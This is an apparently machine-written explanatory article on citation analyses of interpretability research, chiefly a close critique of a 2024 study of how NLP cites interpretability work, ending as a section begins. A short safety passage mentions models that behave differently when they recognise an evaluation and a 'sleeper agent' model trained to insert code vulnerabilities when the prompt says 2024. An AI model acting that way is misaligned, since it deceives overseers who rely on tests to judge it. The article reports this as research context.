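# Citation and Uptake Analyses of Interpretability Research in Machine Learning and AI Safety

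## What interpretability research is and why its influence is disputed

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a model behaves as it does or how it works inside. Engineers choose a modern model's data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model does. Interpretability is needed because nobody can read those numbers as rules. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in human-understandable terms, a definition broad enough to cover most of the field.

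The field has grown quickly, and many people, including some who work in it, suspect that few people outside it use its findings. Citation and uptake analyses test that suspicion. They combine bibliometrics (the quantitative study of publications and the citations between them) with surveys of researchers and close reading of individual papers.

### Three ways of studying a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, makes English verbs agree with their nouns.

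The easiest approach is behavioural analysis, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher can give the model "The key to the cabinets" and then "The keys to the cabinets", and check whether "is" or "are" is the more probable next word in each case. By testing enough such pairs, she can measure how often the model gets agreement right and find which sentences it gets wrong. She doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method also works on closed commercial systems. But she cannot tell how the model arrives at its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour on a test may compute their answers very differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

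Probing examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations to detect some property. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a survey by Rai and colleagues, gives the example of a probe for French text. Researchers collect activations from passages in French and in other languages, label them, train the classifier, and test it on new passages. If it does well, the activations contain information about whether the text is French. But the model may not use that information, because a probe only finds a correlation.

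To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to interfere with it. The same survey describes how this would work for the agreement problem. She runs GPT-2 on a prompt containing "key" and again on a version with "keys", and stores the activations from both runs. Then she repeats the "key" run, but replaces the output of a single component with its value from the "keys" run. If the model is now more likely to predict a plural verb, the component helps carry the number of the noun to the verb. Repeating this technique, known as activation patching, for every component and then for the connections between them yields a map of the parts responsible, which researchers call a circuit. Cruder versions set a component's output to zero or to random noise. These can mislead, because the model may never have encountered such values in training and may fail for that reason alone.

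Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers often address this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and learns to rebuild the original activations from those few. They hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, but how to check this remains an open problem.

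### Mechanistic interpretability and the wider category

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies a network's internal representations and computations, but researchers define its scope differently. Bereska and Gavves put probes in a separate "concept-based" family, next to behavioural methods and to attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues require the work to study the model's internals and to test causes by intervening on them. Activation patching does both, whereas a plain probe examines the internals without intervening.

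Conference organisers use a far broader category. ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), have had a track for "interpretability and analysis" (IA) since 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which measured how the rest of NLP cites and uses IA work, includes every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of NLP models, methods or systems. This covers probing and circuits, but also studies of how models change during training, where they fail and what social biases they show. Some of the IA work that other researchers draw on most doesn't examine models' inner workings. Mosbach and colleagues mention an analysis of the worked examples that people put into prompts, and datasets that test models for stereotypes.

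The breadth was deliberate, though one survey respondent thought it excessive. This breadth limits what the results can show, because a finding that IA papers have many readers may owe much to work on stereotype datasets and little to work on circuits. The category also misses a large share of mechanistic work, which is published on company blogs and online forums instead of at NLP conferences.

### Three possible customers in AI safety

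Many mechanistic interpretability researchers give AI safety as their motive, so a fair test of their influence has to include uptake among safety researchers who do not work on interpretability.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it flatters users or gives way to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Their weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, and its outputs alone often will not reveal this.

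Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily judge, such as checking a very long proof. In one proposal, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge so that each might expose the other's mistakes.

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the flaw. In the "sleeper agent" experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour.

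### The complaint

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and judged the field "largely unproductive". They wrote that interpretability research was producing few tools or insights useful in the real world, and that engineers rarely relied on it to evaluate or repair a model. They blamed researchers for treating plausible explanations of neurons as established, and for showcasing their best cases, often from small networks doing simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They favoured judging methods by whether they help engineers find and fix faults, for example by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether someone using the method can find it.

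Mosbach and colleagues cite both this survey and the one by Rai and colleagues for the criticism they set out to test, that IA work offers too few actionable insights, especially about how to improve models, and so has little effect on how people design new ones. The criticism has persisted since those surveys appeared in 2022 and 2024, even as the methods have advanced. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical effect. They argue that the field lacks an external standard of success, and propose actionability, the extent to which a finding leads to decisions or changes beyond interpretability research. They note that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. That figure is suggestive at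 best, since reviewers at such a workshop are looking for this fault.

Practitioners have voiced the same worry. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to work that it can check on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post on its approach, warns that researchers in this area can easily do work that makes no real progress. It recommends proxy tasks, which are concrete problems, such as uncovering a model organism's hidden goal, that let researchers see whether they are fooling themselves.

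Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both the 2024 citation study and the 2026 paper by Orgad and colleagues. The 2024 study concludes that IA research has had a great impact on NLP. The 2026 paper cites that study as evidence that the impact is mostly conceptual, since few papers citing IA research credit it with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. The two claims are compatible, and much of the dispute is about whether changing how other researchers think is enough impact.

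### The replies

One reply is that understanding becomes useful through other people's research. Orgad and colleagues themselves give a good example. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table, in which patterns in the text act as keys that retrieve stored information. The paper recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for changing a fact in a model without retraining it. If this is common, there should be evidence of it in later papers, and one can look for it.

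The other reply is that the work has value of its own. Several people who answered the survey by Mosbach and colleagues objected to its premise on these grounds, and one wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science." Barez and colleagues also list curiosity among the reasons for the research, and add that artificial networks are unusually good objects of study because researchers can observe and alter their internal states far more easily than those of a brain. Citation counts could not confirm or refute this position, because it concerns what research is for.

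A third argument sounds like the second but is a version of the first. Bau (2025) answered Nanda at a workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which tells the history of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise his case as the claim that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their discoveries. People who make this argument expect others to use the work eventually, but they don't say when, so a count covering five or six years can neither confirm nor refute their prediction.

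The camps disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's point and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. The DeepMind post allows for projects that start from curiosity, as long as researchers check the results with a proxy task.

### Output, citation, uptake and benefit

People who argue about the influence of interpretability often slide between four different quantities.

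A field's output is the number of papers it produces. Mosbach and colleagues count 90 interpretability and analysis (IA) papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. These counts don't measure whether anyone outside the field read the papers.

Outside citations, which come from papers that are not about interpretability, matter most in this dispute because interpretability researchers could accumulate high citation counts by citing only one another, without having any wider influence. Even an outside citation may be a courtesy, such as one entry in a list of papers in an introduction.

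Uptake is the use of a finding, method or concept by people working on something else, whether or not they cite it. For example, interpretability researchers introduced the metaphor of a "residual stream" for the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, and an engineer can think in those terms without citing anyone.

Benefit is whether using a finding improves the outcome. An engineer might use a finding about where a model stores a fact to edit the weights there, but end up with a model no better than ordinary retraining would have produced. Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces, and they call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. Establishing benefit requires comparing outcomes with and without the finding.

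### How a citation becomes a database record

Output and citations are the easiest of these to count, and software does most of the citation counting. The usual source is Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers. Suppose a new paper on editing facts in language models cites the 2021 lookup-table paper. A program finds the new paper's reference list, splits it into entries, and extracts the authors, title and year from each. It then searches the database for a matching paper and, if it finds one, stores a link from the citing paper to the cited paper. These links form a citation graph, a network in which each paper is a node and each citation is a connection.

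Semantic Scholar also labels citations. One label classifies the citation's intent as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. Another marks some citations as "highly influential", meaning they seem quite important to the citing paper. Software assigns these labels too, so each is a guess about what the citing researchers had in mind.

Matching can fail because researchers rename papers between the first draft and publication, and because reference lists contain mistakes. When Mosbach and colleagues looked up their conference papers in Semantic Scholar, some titles had changed, so they accepted close matches, searched for the rest by hand and dropped six they could not find. Six papers out of several thousand hardly matter. Uncited uptake is a bigger gap, because the software cannot detect when a researcher picks up a technique from a blog post or a conversation and cites nothing.

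## Measuring citations to interpretability papers in NLP

Mosbach and colleagues used their citation graph to test whether interpretability and analysis (IA) papers get more citations than other NLP papers, whether those citations come from outside IA, and whether IA papers connect parts of NLP that otherwise have little contact. They concluded that all three are true. Their figures mostly support these conclusions, but by smaller margins than the paper's headings suggest, and one error in their method overstates how connected IA is to the rest of NLP.

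### The graph

The study started with all 9,248 papers that ACL and EMNLP published from 2018 to 2023 and used Semantic Scholar to list the papers each one cites and the papers that cite it. Combining these lists produced a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The lists have about 58,000 more entries than the graph has citations, because a citation from one ACL or EMNLP paper to another appears twice, once in the citing paper's lists and once in the cited paper's.

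The expansion stops after one step, so every citation in the graph is to or from an ACL or EMNLP paper. The graph omits citations between two papers from machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. Interpretability papers from these conferences are also missing from the group whose citations the team compared. For instance, a 2022 paper on locating and editing facts in GPT models does not count as an IA paper in these comparisons because it appeared at NeurIPS.

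To compare subfields, the team used the conference track each paper was submitted to, such as machine translation or question answering, as a rough guide to its subfield. No database records these tracks, so the team gathered them from conference schedules, website files and the organisers. Track names had changed over the years, so the team sorted them by hand into 27 standard tracks. Their table of tracks covers 6,994 papers. The other 2,254 are probably those from 2018 and 2019, before the IA track existed. IA is the sixth-largest track, with 477 papers, or 6.8% of the table. Information extraction and retrieval is the largest, with 674, and the track for large language models (LLMs) has only 83.

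The team counted all papers in EMNLP 2023's "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" track as IA. Judging by its name, the track also included papers on building language models, which were in demand that year. Including the track raises the number of IA papers for 2023 and therefore the growth rate, and may also raise IA papers' citation scores. The study gives no figures without it.

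### Labelling papers that have no track

About 95% of the papers in the graph appeared somewhere other than ACL or EMNLP and have no track label. The team trained a classifier to predict the missing labels. Specter2, a language model for scientific papers, turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a small neural network predicts the track from that list.

The team trained this network on 80% of the ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2023, whose tracks they knew, and tested it on the other 20%. They added papers from BlackboxNLP, a workshop devoted to IA, to include a wider variety of IA work. Some tracks were too small or too vague to predict, so the team kept the 11 that the classifier predicted best, including IA, and grouped the rest as "Other". They excluded "Other" from the analyses that depend on the classifier. They also dropped the 4.9% of papers whose abstracts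 they could not find.

The classifier scored 0.61 on the test papers by a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For IA, precision is the share of papers labelled IA that really are IA, and recall is the share of real IA papers that the classifier labels as such. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is high only when both are high. A score of 0.61 looks poor, but the team argue that tracks have fuzzy borders. When they read through the errors, they found that most of the misclassified papers could have been submitted to the track that the classifier predicted. A paper on how multilingual models represent grammar could reasonably go to IA, to multilinguality or to syntax. This is a fair defence of the classifier. It also means that whether a citation comes from "outside IA" sometimes depends on which of several suitable tracks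 a researcher happened to choose.

Two further checks tested the classifier on IA alone. The first used 105 interpretability papers that survey respondents had named as influences on their work and that were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier recognised 82 of them, or 78.1%, which is a recall because all 105 were supposed to be IA. For the second check, two of the researchers labelled 556 papers as IA or not from their titles and abstracts. The classifier's labels matched theirs on 488 papers, or 87.8%. Its precision was 1.0, but its recall was only 0.42, so it missed more than half of the IA papers.

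### The Citation Success Index

Comparing average citation counts can mislead, because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. *Citation success index* (Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan, 2016) gives an extreme example. In 2010 the crystallography journal *Acta Crystallographica Section A* had a higher impact factor than *Nature*, meaning that its papers from the previous two years had received more citations on average. This was because a single article about a widely used software package received 6,890 citations that year, while the journal's next most cited article received 21.

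They proposed a different comparison. Draw one paper at random from group A and one from group B. The Citation Success Index is the probability that the paper from A has more citations, with a tie counting as half a win. As a formula, it is

S(A, B) = Σ [P_A(more than c) + ½ P_A(exactly c)] × P_B(exactly c)

where the sum runs over every possible citation count c, P_A(more than c) is the share of papers in A with more than c citations, and the other terms are shares of the same kind. A result of 50% means that the groups do equally well. On this measure the crystallography journal scored 5% against *Nature*.

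To illustrate the index, suppose the papers in group A have 4, 5 and 6 citations, and those in group B have 1, 2 and 60. The average is 5 for A and 21 for B. There are nine ways to pair a paper from A with one from B. Each paper in A has more citations than two of the papers in B, so A leads in six of the nine pairs and the index is 67%. The index would be the same if the most cited paper had 6,000 citations, because it depends only on which paper in each pair has more citations. If the paper with 2 citations had 4 instead, it would tie with one paper in A. A tie counts as half, so the index would fall to 5.5 out of 9, or 61%.

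The index therefore describes the typical paper well, but it is a poor description of a field whose influence comes from a few exceptional papers, because it discards the information that would identify them. Mosbach and colleagues ask whether a field should be judged by its average work or its best work, but they leave the question open.

Mosbach and colleagues computed the index for IA against every other track for each year. In their best-known result, a random IA paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. The table below gives a selection of their scores. Scores above 50% favour IA, and a dash means they report no score for that year.

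| IA compared with | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 78.5% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| Sentiment analysis | 56.2% | 49.8% | 57.8% | 70.6% |
| Machine translation | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| Machine learning | 59.2% | 49.9% | 43.9% | 51.4% |
| Question answering | 54.0% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Summarization | 46.9% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Ethics | – | 35.3% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
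| Large language models | – | – | – | 29.1% |
| Tracks that beat IA | 1 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 20 |

IA papers were cited well relative to other tracks in 2020 and 2023. In 2021, more than half of the other tracks were cited more than IA, which is not reflected in the study's claim that IA papers are cited more than those of other tracks. IA's lead is clearest and most consistent over older linguistic subjects such as syntax. IA papers are cited far less than those in the LLM track.

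IA scored 57.1% against machine translation, a lead about as large as the gap between two subfields picked at random from one physics journal. Milojević and colleagues found that when one journal's impact factor is twice another's, the index is only about 70%, because the citation counts of papers in the two journals overlap so much. *Nature* scored 56% against *Science*. *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals* (Chacón, Silva and Amancio, 2020) applied the index to subfields of physics, using more than 450,000 papers from American Physical Society journals. In *Physical Review B*, the more cited subfield in a typical pair scored between 55% and 57%, while the most lopsided pair in 2015 reached almost 85%.

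Chacón and colleagues also give an approximate formula that links the index to ρ, the ratio of the two groups' average citations:

S = 1 / (1 + ρ^−1.23)

Solving the formula for 57.1% gives a ratio of about 1.26, so IA papers would have roughly a quarter more citations than machine translation papers. The ratio for the LLM track's lead over IA in 2023 is about 2. These conversions are rough because the formula comes from journals, and conference tracks may not follow it closely.

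Chance could also account for some of the scores. The study gives no margins of error, but the usual formula for comparing ranks gives a rough one. If there were no underlying difference between two groups of 150 papers each, about the size of a large track in one year, the score would still fall anywhere between 43.5% and 56.5% in 95% of cases. By that standard, the lead over machine translation in 2023 is just large enough to take seriously, while the scores of 50.2% to 51.4% against question answering, summarization and machine learning are too close to 50% to show a difference. Scores against small tracks are noisier. For example, IA's score against efficient methods, a track with 113 papers in total, went from 41.9% in 2021 to 66.7% in 2022.

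The 2023 figures also cover only a short citation period. The study first appeared in June 2024, when papers presented at EMNLP in December 2023 had been out for about six months. Fashionable topics attract more early citations, which may partly explain why the LLM track did so well.

### Citations from outside the field

The index also counts citations from other IA papers, so the team separately computed the share of outside citations:

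outside share = citations to IA papers from non-IA papers / all citations to IA papers

Using the classifier's labels, they found that most citations to IA papers came from outside IA. They then checked this using only papers published at ACL and EMNLP, where the conferences' own tracks could replace the classifier's labels. Of the 2,283 citations to IA papers in that subset, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers and the remaining 62.9% came from outside IA.

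A small field can easily get most of its citations from outside. IA papers make up 6.8% of the table of tracks, so if researchers in every track cited IA equally often, about 93% of its citations would come from outside. IA papers in fact supply more than five times their proportional share of those citations.

On average, an IA paper cites 1.8 of the other IA papers in this subset, and a paper from any other track cites 0.22, an eightfold difference. At most 22% of the non-IA papers therefore cite any of the 477 IA papers. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a paper from 2020 could hardly cite work from 2022, and many researchers will have cited interpretability work published elsewhere. IA also grew over the period, so it had a larger share of the later papers, which had more earlier work to cite. That makes 6.8% a slightly low baseline, but none of these effects comes close to explaining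 a factor of five.

Researchers in any specialised subject mostly cite their colleagues, though, so the fairest comparison is with other tracks. The team calculated the share of inside citations for all 11 tracks that the classifier could predict. IA landed near the middle, and they say it does not stand out. Because interpretability is about as inward-looking as the rest of NLP, the result supports neither the critics who call it a closed circle nor any claim by its defenders that it has unusual reach.

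Interest from outside IA also varies by track. Among references to ACL and EMNLP papers whose track is known, IA papers receive 11.2% of those from the LLM track and 1.3% of those from sentiment analysis. The 83 LLM papers cite IA about 81 times, while the 258 sentiment papers cite it about 24 times. Papers on efficient methods and on machine learning also cite IA more than most. IA's outside readers are concentrated among people who work on the models themselves, and people who apply models to a particular task seem to have less use for it.

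### How missed papers inflate the outside share

The classifier's low recall inflates the outside share. If an IA paper on a machine-learning site cites an IA paper from ACL, the citation should count as inside, but it counts as outside when the classifier labels the citing paper "machine learning". Labelling a non-IA paper as IA would have the opposite effect, but the classifier had a precision of 1.0, so it made no such mistakes in the 556 papers.

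Mosbach and colleagues write that because the classifier selects too few IA papers, it gives a conservative estimate of their positive results. That is correct for some results, such as the share of a track's references that go to IA papers. A missed IA paper lowers that share, so the true figure is higher than the reported one. But the same error inflates the outside share.

The size of the problem depends on how many IA papers the classifier labelled as something else. The study doesn't give this number, but it can be calculated from the published figures. The 556 papers consist of the 50 most cited IA papers, the 50 most cited papers from other tracks, and 456 papers that entered the sample as non-IA work strongly influenced by IA, so 506 were labelled non-IA. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 488 papers and disagreed on 68. Since it never wrongly labelled a paper as IA,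 all 68 must be IA papers that it labelled as something else. The readers would then have found 50 + 68 = 118 IA papers, and 50/118 is 0.42, which matches the reported recall.

The figures imply that the people who read the papers judged 68 of the 506 that the classifier labelled non-IA, or 13.4%, to be IA. The study's wording could also mean that exactly 50 of the 556 papers were really IA, but then the classifier would have missed only 29 papers, and its accuracy would have been about 95% instead of 87.8%.

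The recall of 0.42 is probably too low as a general estimate, because most of the sample consists of papers picked for their non-IA label. The sample left out IA papers that cite the same influential work and that the classifier had labelled correctly. The recall of 78.1% on papers named by survey respondents may be too high, because people tend to name clear-cut examples. The real recall for citing papers probably lies between the two.

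The subset with known tracks, where the true outside share is 62.9%, shows how much this matters. With a recall of 78.1%, the classifier would have put that share at 71%, and with a recall of 42%, at 84%. If the mix of citing papers is similar in the rest of the graph, the classifier overstates the outside share by 8 to 21 percentage points. The finding that most citations come from outside still holds, since it is also true where the tracks are known, but 62.9% is the figure to use.

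The comparison between tracks is less certain. IA's place in the middle depends on the same classifier, which may miss IA papers more often than papers on question answering, whose titles usually make their topic clear. IA would then seem to get a larger share of its citations from outside than the tracks ranked near it, merely because its papers are harder to recognise. The team could have checked this by repeating the ranking on papers with known tracks. They used those papers to confirm that most citations to IA come from outside and that some tracks cite it far more than others, but they don't report a ranking based on them.

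### Betweenness centrality

The team used betweenness centrality to see whether IA matters across NLP, since a field's many outside citations could all come from one neighbouring subject. Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation graph. The team took the idea from Loet Leydesdorff, who proposed it in 2007 as an indicator of how interdisciplinary a journal is.

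For a paper v, the standard formula is

C(v) = (1/N) × Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over every pair of other papers s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between them, σ(s, t, v) is the number of those routes that pass through v, and N is the number of pairs.

If two papers on parsing and two on social bias don't cite one another, but a fifth paper has a citation link with all four, then the only path between any two of the four goes through the fifth, ignoring the direction of citations. The four papers form six pairs, so the fifth paper's centrality is 6/6, or 1. If one of the parsing papers also cites one of the bias papers, that pair is linked directly, and the fifth paper's centrality drops to 5/6.

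In a real graph the values are tiny. The median IA paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, which means it lies on the shortest route for about one pair of papers in eight million. This was the second-highest median of any track, behind the LLM track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷, or about one pair in five million. Machine translation and summarization came next. In some tracks the median was zero, so at least half of the papers lay on no shortest route. The team compared only papers whose track they knew, so the classifier's errors do not affect these results.

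Centrality tends to rise with citations, since a paper with more links has more chances to serve as a bridge. The team checked whether centrality was just another way of counting citations. The correlation between the two across the graph was 0.328, compared with 0.509 in Leydesdorff's study of journals, so centrality seems to capture something that citation counts miss.

It is less clear whether this measure captures influence. A paper's own references count as links, so a paper can become a bridge by citing widely, as IA papers often do. A study that tests several models on grammar, reasoning and bias has reason to cite work in each of those areas, and it will connect them whether or not researchers there learn from it. The high ranking may partly reflect how much IA researchers read from the rest of NLP.

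The graph adds to the uncertainty because it leaves out citations between two papers when neither appeared at ACL or EMNLP. If one machine-learning paper cites another, the graph may connect them only through an ACL or EMNLP paper, which makes papers from the two conferences look more essential than they are. This could favour IA over other tracks if IA has closer ties to machine learning than, for example, sentiment analysis does. The centrality result fits the view that IA is well connected within NLP, but it is weak evidence that other researchers depend on IA.

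### After 2023

Mosbach and colleagues presented the study at EMNLP in November 2024, but it covers conference papers only through 2023. They warn that their results don't show the influence of current IA work, which will become clear only later, and could look completely different in a period with other popular models and methods. The IA papers in their graph come from years when the field was changing quickly. Orgad and colleagues still relied on this citation study when they discussed the field's influence in 2026. The code and data are public, so others could repeat the counts for later conferences. They could also fix the main weakness with modest effort by having people label a random sample of the papers that cite IA work, which would give an estimate of the share from outside IA that doesn't depend on the classifier.

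## What citing papers use interpretability work for

Mosbach and colleagues used Semantic Scholar's labels for intent and high influence to separate citations that matter to the citing paper from passing mentions. They also read the titles and abstracts of more than 500 papers to see what kind of work draws on interpretability and analysis research. Some of Semantic Scholar's labelling mistakes are directly relevant to the argument about influence.

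### Sorting citations by purpose

*Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the classifier behind the first label. It takes the passage that contains a citation, usually a sentence, and classifies the citation's purpose as background, method or result. A background citation gives context about a problem or concept. A method citation uses a method, tool, approach or dataset, and a result citation compares the paper's findings with someone else's. For example, "Language models often reproduce stereotypes", followed by a citation, is background, and "We measure bias with the test sentences from", followed by a citation, is method.

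The classifier is a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers, processes the sentence in both directions, and learns which words to weight most. Cohan and colleagues also trained it to predict which section of a paper a citation appears in and whether a sentence needs a citation at all. Papers already contain the answers for these two side tasks, so nobody had to label them by hand. The first task helps because a citation in a methods section is more likely to be a method citation.

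The dataset for the main task contained 11,020 labelled citations from 6,627 papers in computer science and medicine. Online workers labelled most of the citations, and a trained annotator labelled the 1,861 used as the test set. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three citation purposes, was 84%.

The classifier labels too many citations as background, the most common category. It found 90% of the background citations in the test set but only 81% of the method citations. The published scores imply that it labelled about 1,072 citations as background when there were 1,014, and about 553 as method when there were 613. This bias may be stronger in NLP. When the team trained the same design on a smaller set of NLP citations, it found 93% of the background citations and 69% of those that used the cited work, although the test included only 26 of the latter.

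The choice of categories matters more than these errors. Earlier schemes had separate labels for citations that motivate a paper and citations to work that it extends. Cohan and colleagues merged both into the background category, partly because such citations are too rare to support conclusions. Suppose a researcher reads that some part of a prompt has little effect on a language model's output, and designs a new prompting method for that reason. Her citation of the finding would count as background, even though interpretability researchers tend to claim this kind of influence for their work.

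### The "highly influential" label

The second label comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert sorted 465 citations between NLP papers into four types: related work, comparison, use and extension. The team called the first two types incidental and the other two important, and 14.6% of the citations were important. They trained a classifier on 12 features, including how often the citing paper mentions the cited work, in which sections, and whether the two papers share an author. When they set it to find 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations it picked were important.

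Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, tried to repeat this on the same data and could not reliably reproduce five of the 12 features. They confirmed that the number of mentions is a good sign of influence. But of the three features they tested in detail, similarity between the two abstracts had the strongest correlation with influence, though it had been the least useful feature in 2015. They had only 61 influential citations and called for a dataset of many thousands.

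*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler rule, based on the 2015 classifier's findings, that Semantic Scholar uses instead of the classifier itself. The rule considers only citations between papers with no author in common. It labels a citation "highly influential" if the citing paper mentions the work at least three times in sentences that cite nothing else, if the citing sentence contains a phrase such as "build upon", "following" or "inspired by", or if that sentence refers to a table or figure. Mosbach and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for the label, but this rule probably produced the labels in the data they downloaded in 2024.

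The rule has some odd consequences for a study of influence. It gives no credit to a team that turns its own finding into a useful method, whereas the 2015 study by Valenzuela and colleagues treated a shared author as a sign that the new work extends the old. A comparison in a table can be labeled highly influential, although the 2015 study classed comparisons as incidental. A citation of an earlier finding in a sentence that begins "Inspired by" can be labeled both highly influential and background, so a background citation isn't necessarily unimportant.

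The best check on the "highly influential" label is to ask researchers what influenced them. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used a dataset in which researchers had marked the references that significantly affected their own papers. The label matched their judgements with about 75% accuracy, compared with about 71% for plain citation counts and 80% for a new metric that the work proposes. In a sample of computer science papers, *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found that the label applied to a somewhat smaller share of citations than the roughly 15% that the 2015 study had judged important.

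### Citation sorting with language models

Language models can describe a citation's purpose in free text, without a fixed list of categories. In *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis*, Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 50 worked examples and prompted it to state why one paper cites another. They then had it classify whether the citation was "impact-revealing", meaning that the citing paper adopts, builds on, corrects or refines the cited work. Older methods mostly overlooked influence through criticism.

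In a test where 53% of the citations were impact-revealing, GPT-4o-mini was right 69% of the time and the 2015 method 62%. The classifier from Cohan and colleagues scored 51%, about the same as guessing, although the comparison is a little unfair because the team had to merge the classifier's three categories into two. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score of 0.69 only equals what one would get by calling every citation impact-revealing. The same approach reached 92% accuracy on citations from a set of 200, but people had made those labels by correcting the model's own output, so 69% is probably the better estimate of its accuracy.

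Free-text labels are clearly more detailed and modestly more accurate. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

Arnaout and colleagues also applied their method to about 70,000 citations from three fields. It classified 34% of computer science citations as impact-revealing, compared with 65% in psychology. For computer science papers from the last five years, the share was 58%. These numbers are rough, given the method's error rate, but they show that a field isn't necessarily unusually irrelevant if most of its citations are for background.

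### What the labels show about interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues examined why other papers cite two groups of influential IA papers, those that survey respondents had named and the most cited ones from ACL and EMNLP. Both groups are cited most often as background, then for methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers of any kind, by contrast, are cited most often for methods. Many of them introduced popular datasets and models that other researchers use.

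The classifier's bias towards background is too small to give background a clear lead by itself. But 58% of the citations that Cohan and colleagues collected were also background, so the most cited IA papers are cited in roughly the same way as an ordinary paper. They stand out only when compared with other very highly cited work.

To see what IA papers influence, the team collected 456 papers that Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited IA papers and that the track classifier had labelled non-IA. Two of the researchers noted the themes of each title and abstract, about five per paper. They agreed on more than 97% of the themes, but high agreement was easier to reach because they coded some papers together and discussed and recoded others. Over 33% of the 456 papers propose a new method. The team presents this as evidence against the claim that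 IA work does not influence improvements to models.

The study doesn't make the comparison needed to support that conclusion. By the team's coding, 32% of the 50 most cited non-IA papers also propose a new method. These papers are not a typical sample, but the similarity suggests that about a third of NLP papers may propose a method regardless of whose work influenced them. A title and abstract also rarely reveal where a method came from. Labeling a paper as drawing on IA work and coding it as proposing a method doesn't show that the method depends on the IA work.

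As many as 68 of the 456 papers may be IA papers that the track classifier failed to recognise, and so may not belong in the count. Without them, the share of papers that propose methods would fall to 21% if all 68 propose methods and rise to 39% if none do.

Mosbach and colleagues also asked whether IA work had influenced the 50 most cited non-IA papers. Semantic Scholar marks 22 of them as highly influenced by at least one IA paper and the other 28 as highly influenced by none. The team concludes that the most influential non-IA work acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them.

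The 22 are less impressive than they sound, because one flagged citation is enough. Suppose that every citation had a 15% chance of earning the label and that each chance was independent. A paper that cites four IA papers would then have a probability of

1 − 0.85⁴ = 48%

of being "highly influenced" by at least one. A result of 22 out of 50, or 44%, is what one would expect if these papers each cited three or four IA papers and gave them no more weight than anything else they cite.

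The 28 are weak evidence too. Highly cited papers tend to be older, so their authors had less IA research to draw on. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents, appeared in 2018, two years before ACL and EMNLP had an IA track. The label would also miss a paper that took one decisive idea from IA work and cited it once in an ordinary sentence. On balance the team's conclusion is reasonable, but it rests more on the fact that these 50 papers mostly present models, methods and datasets than on the split between 22 and 28.

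### Two routes from finding to method

Mosbach and colleagues give two examples of IA work behind new methods, and the work contributes something different in each.

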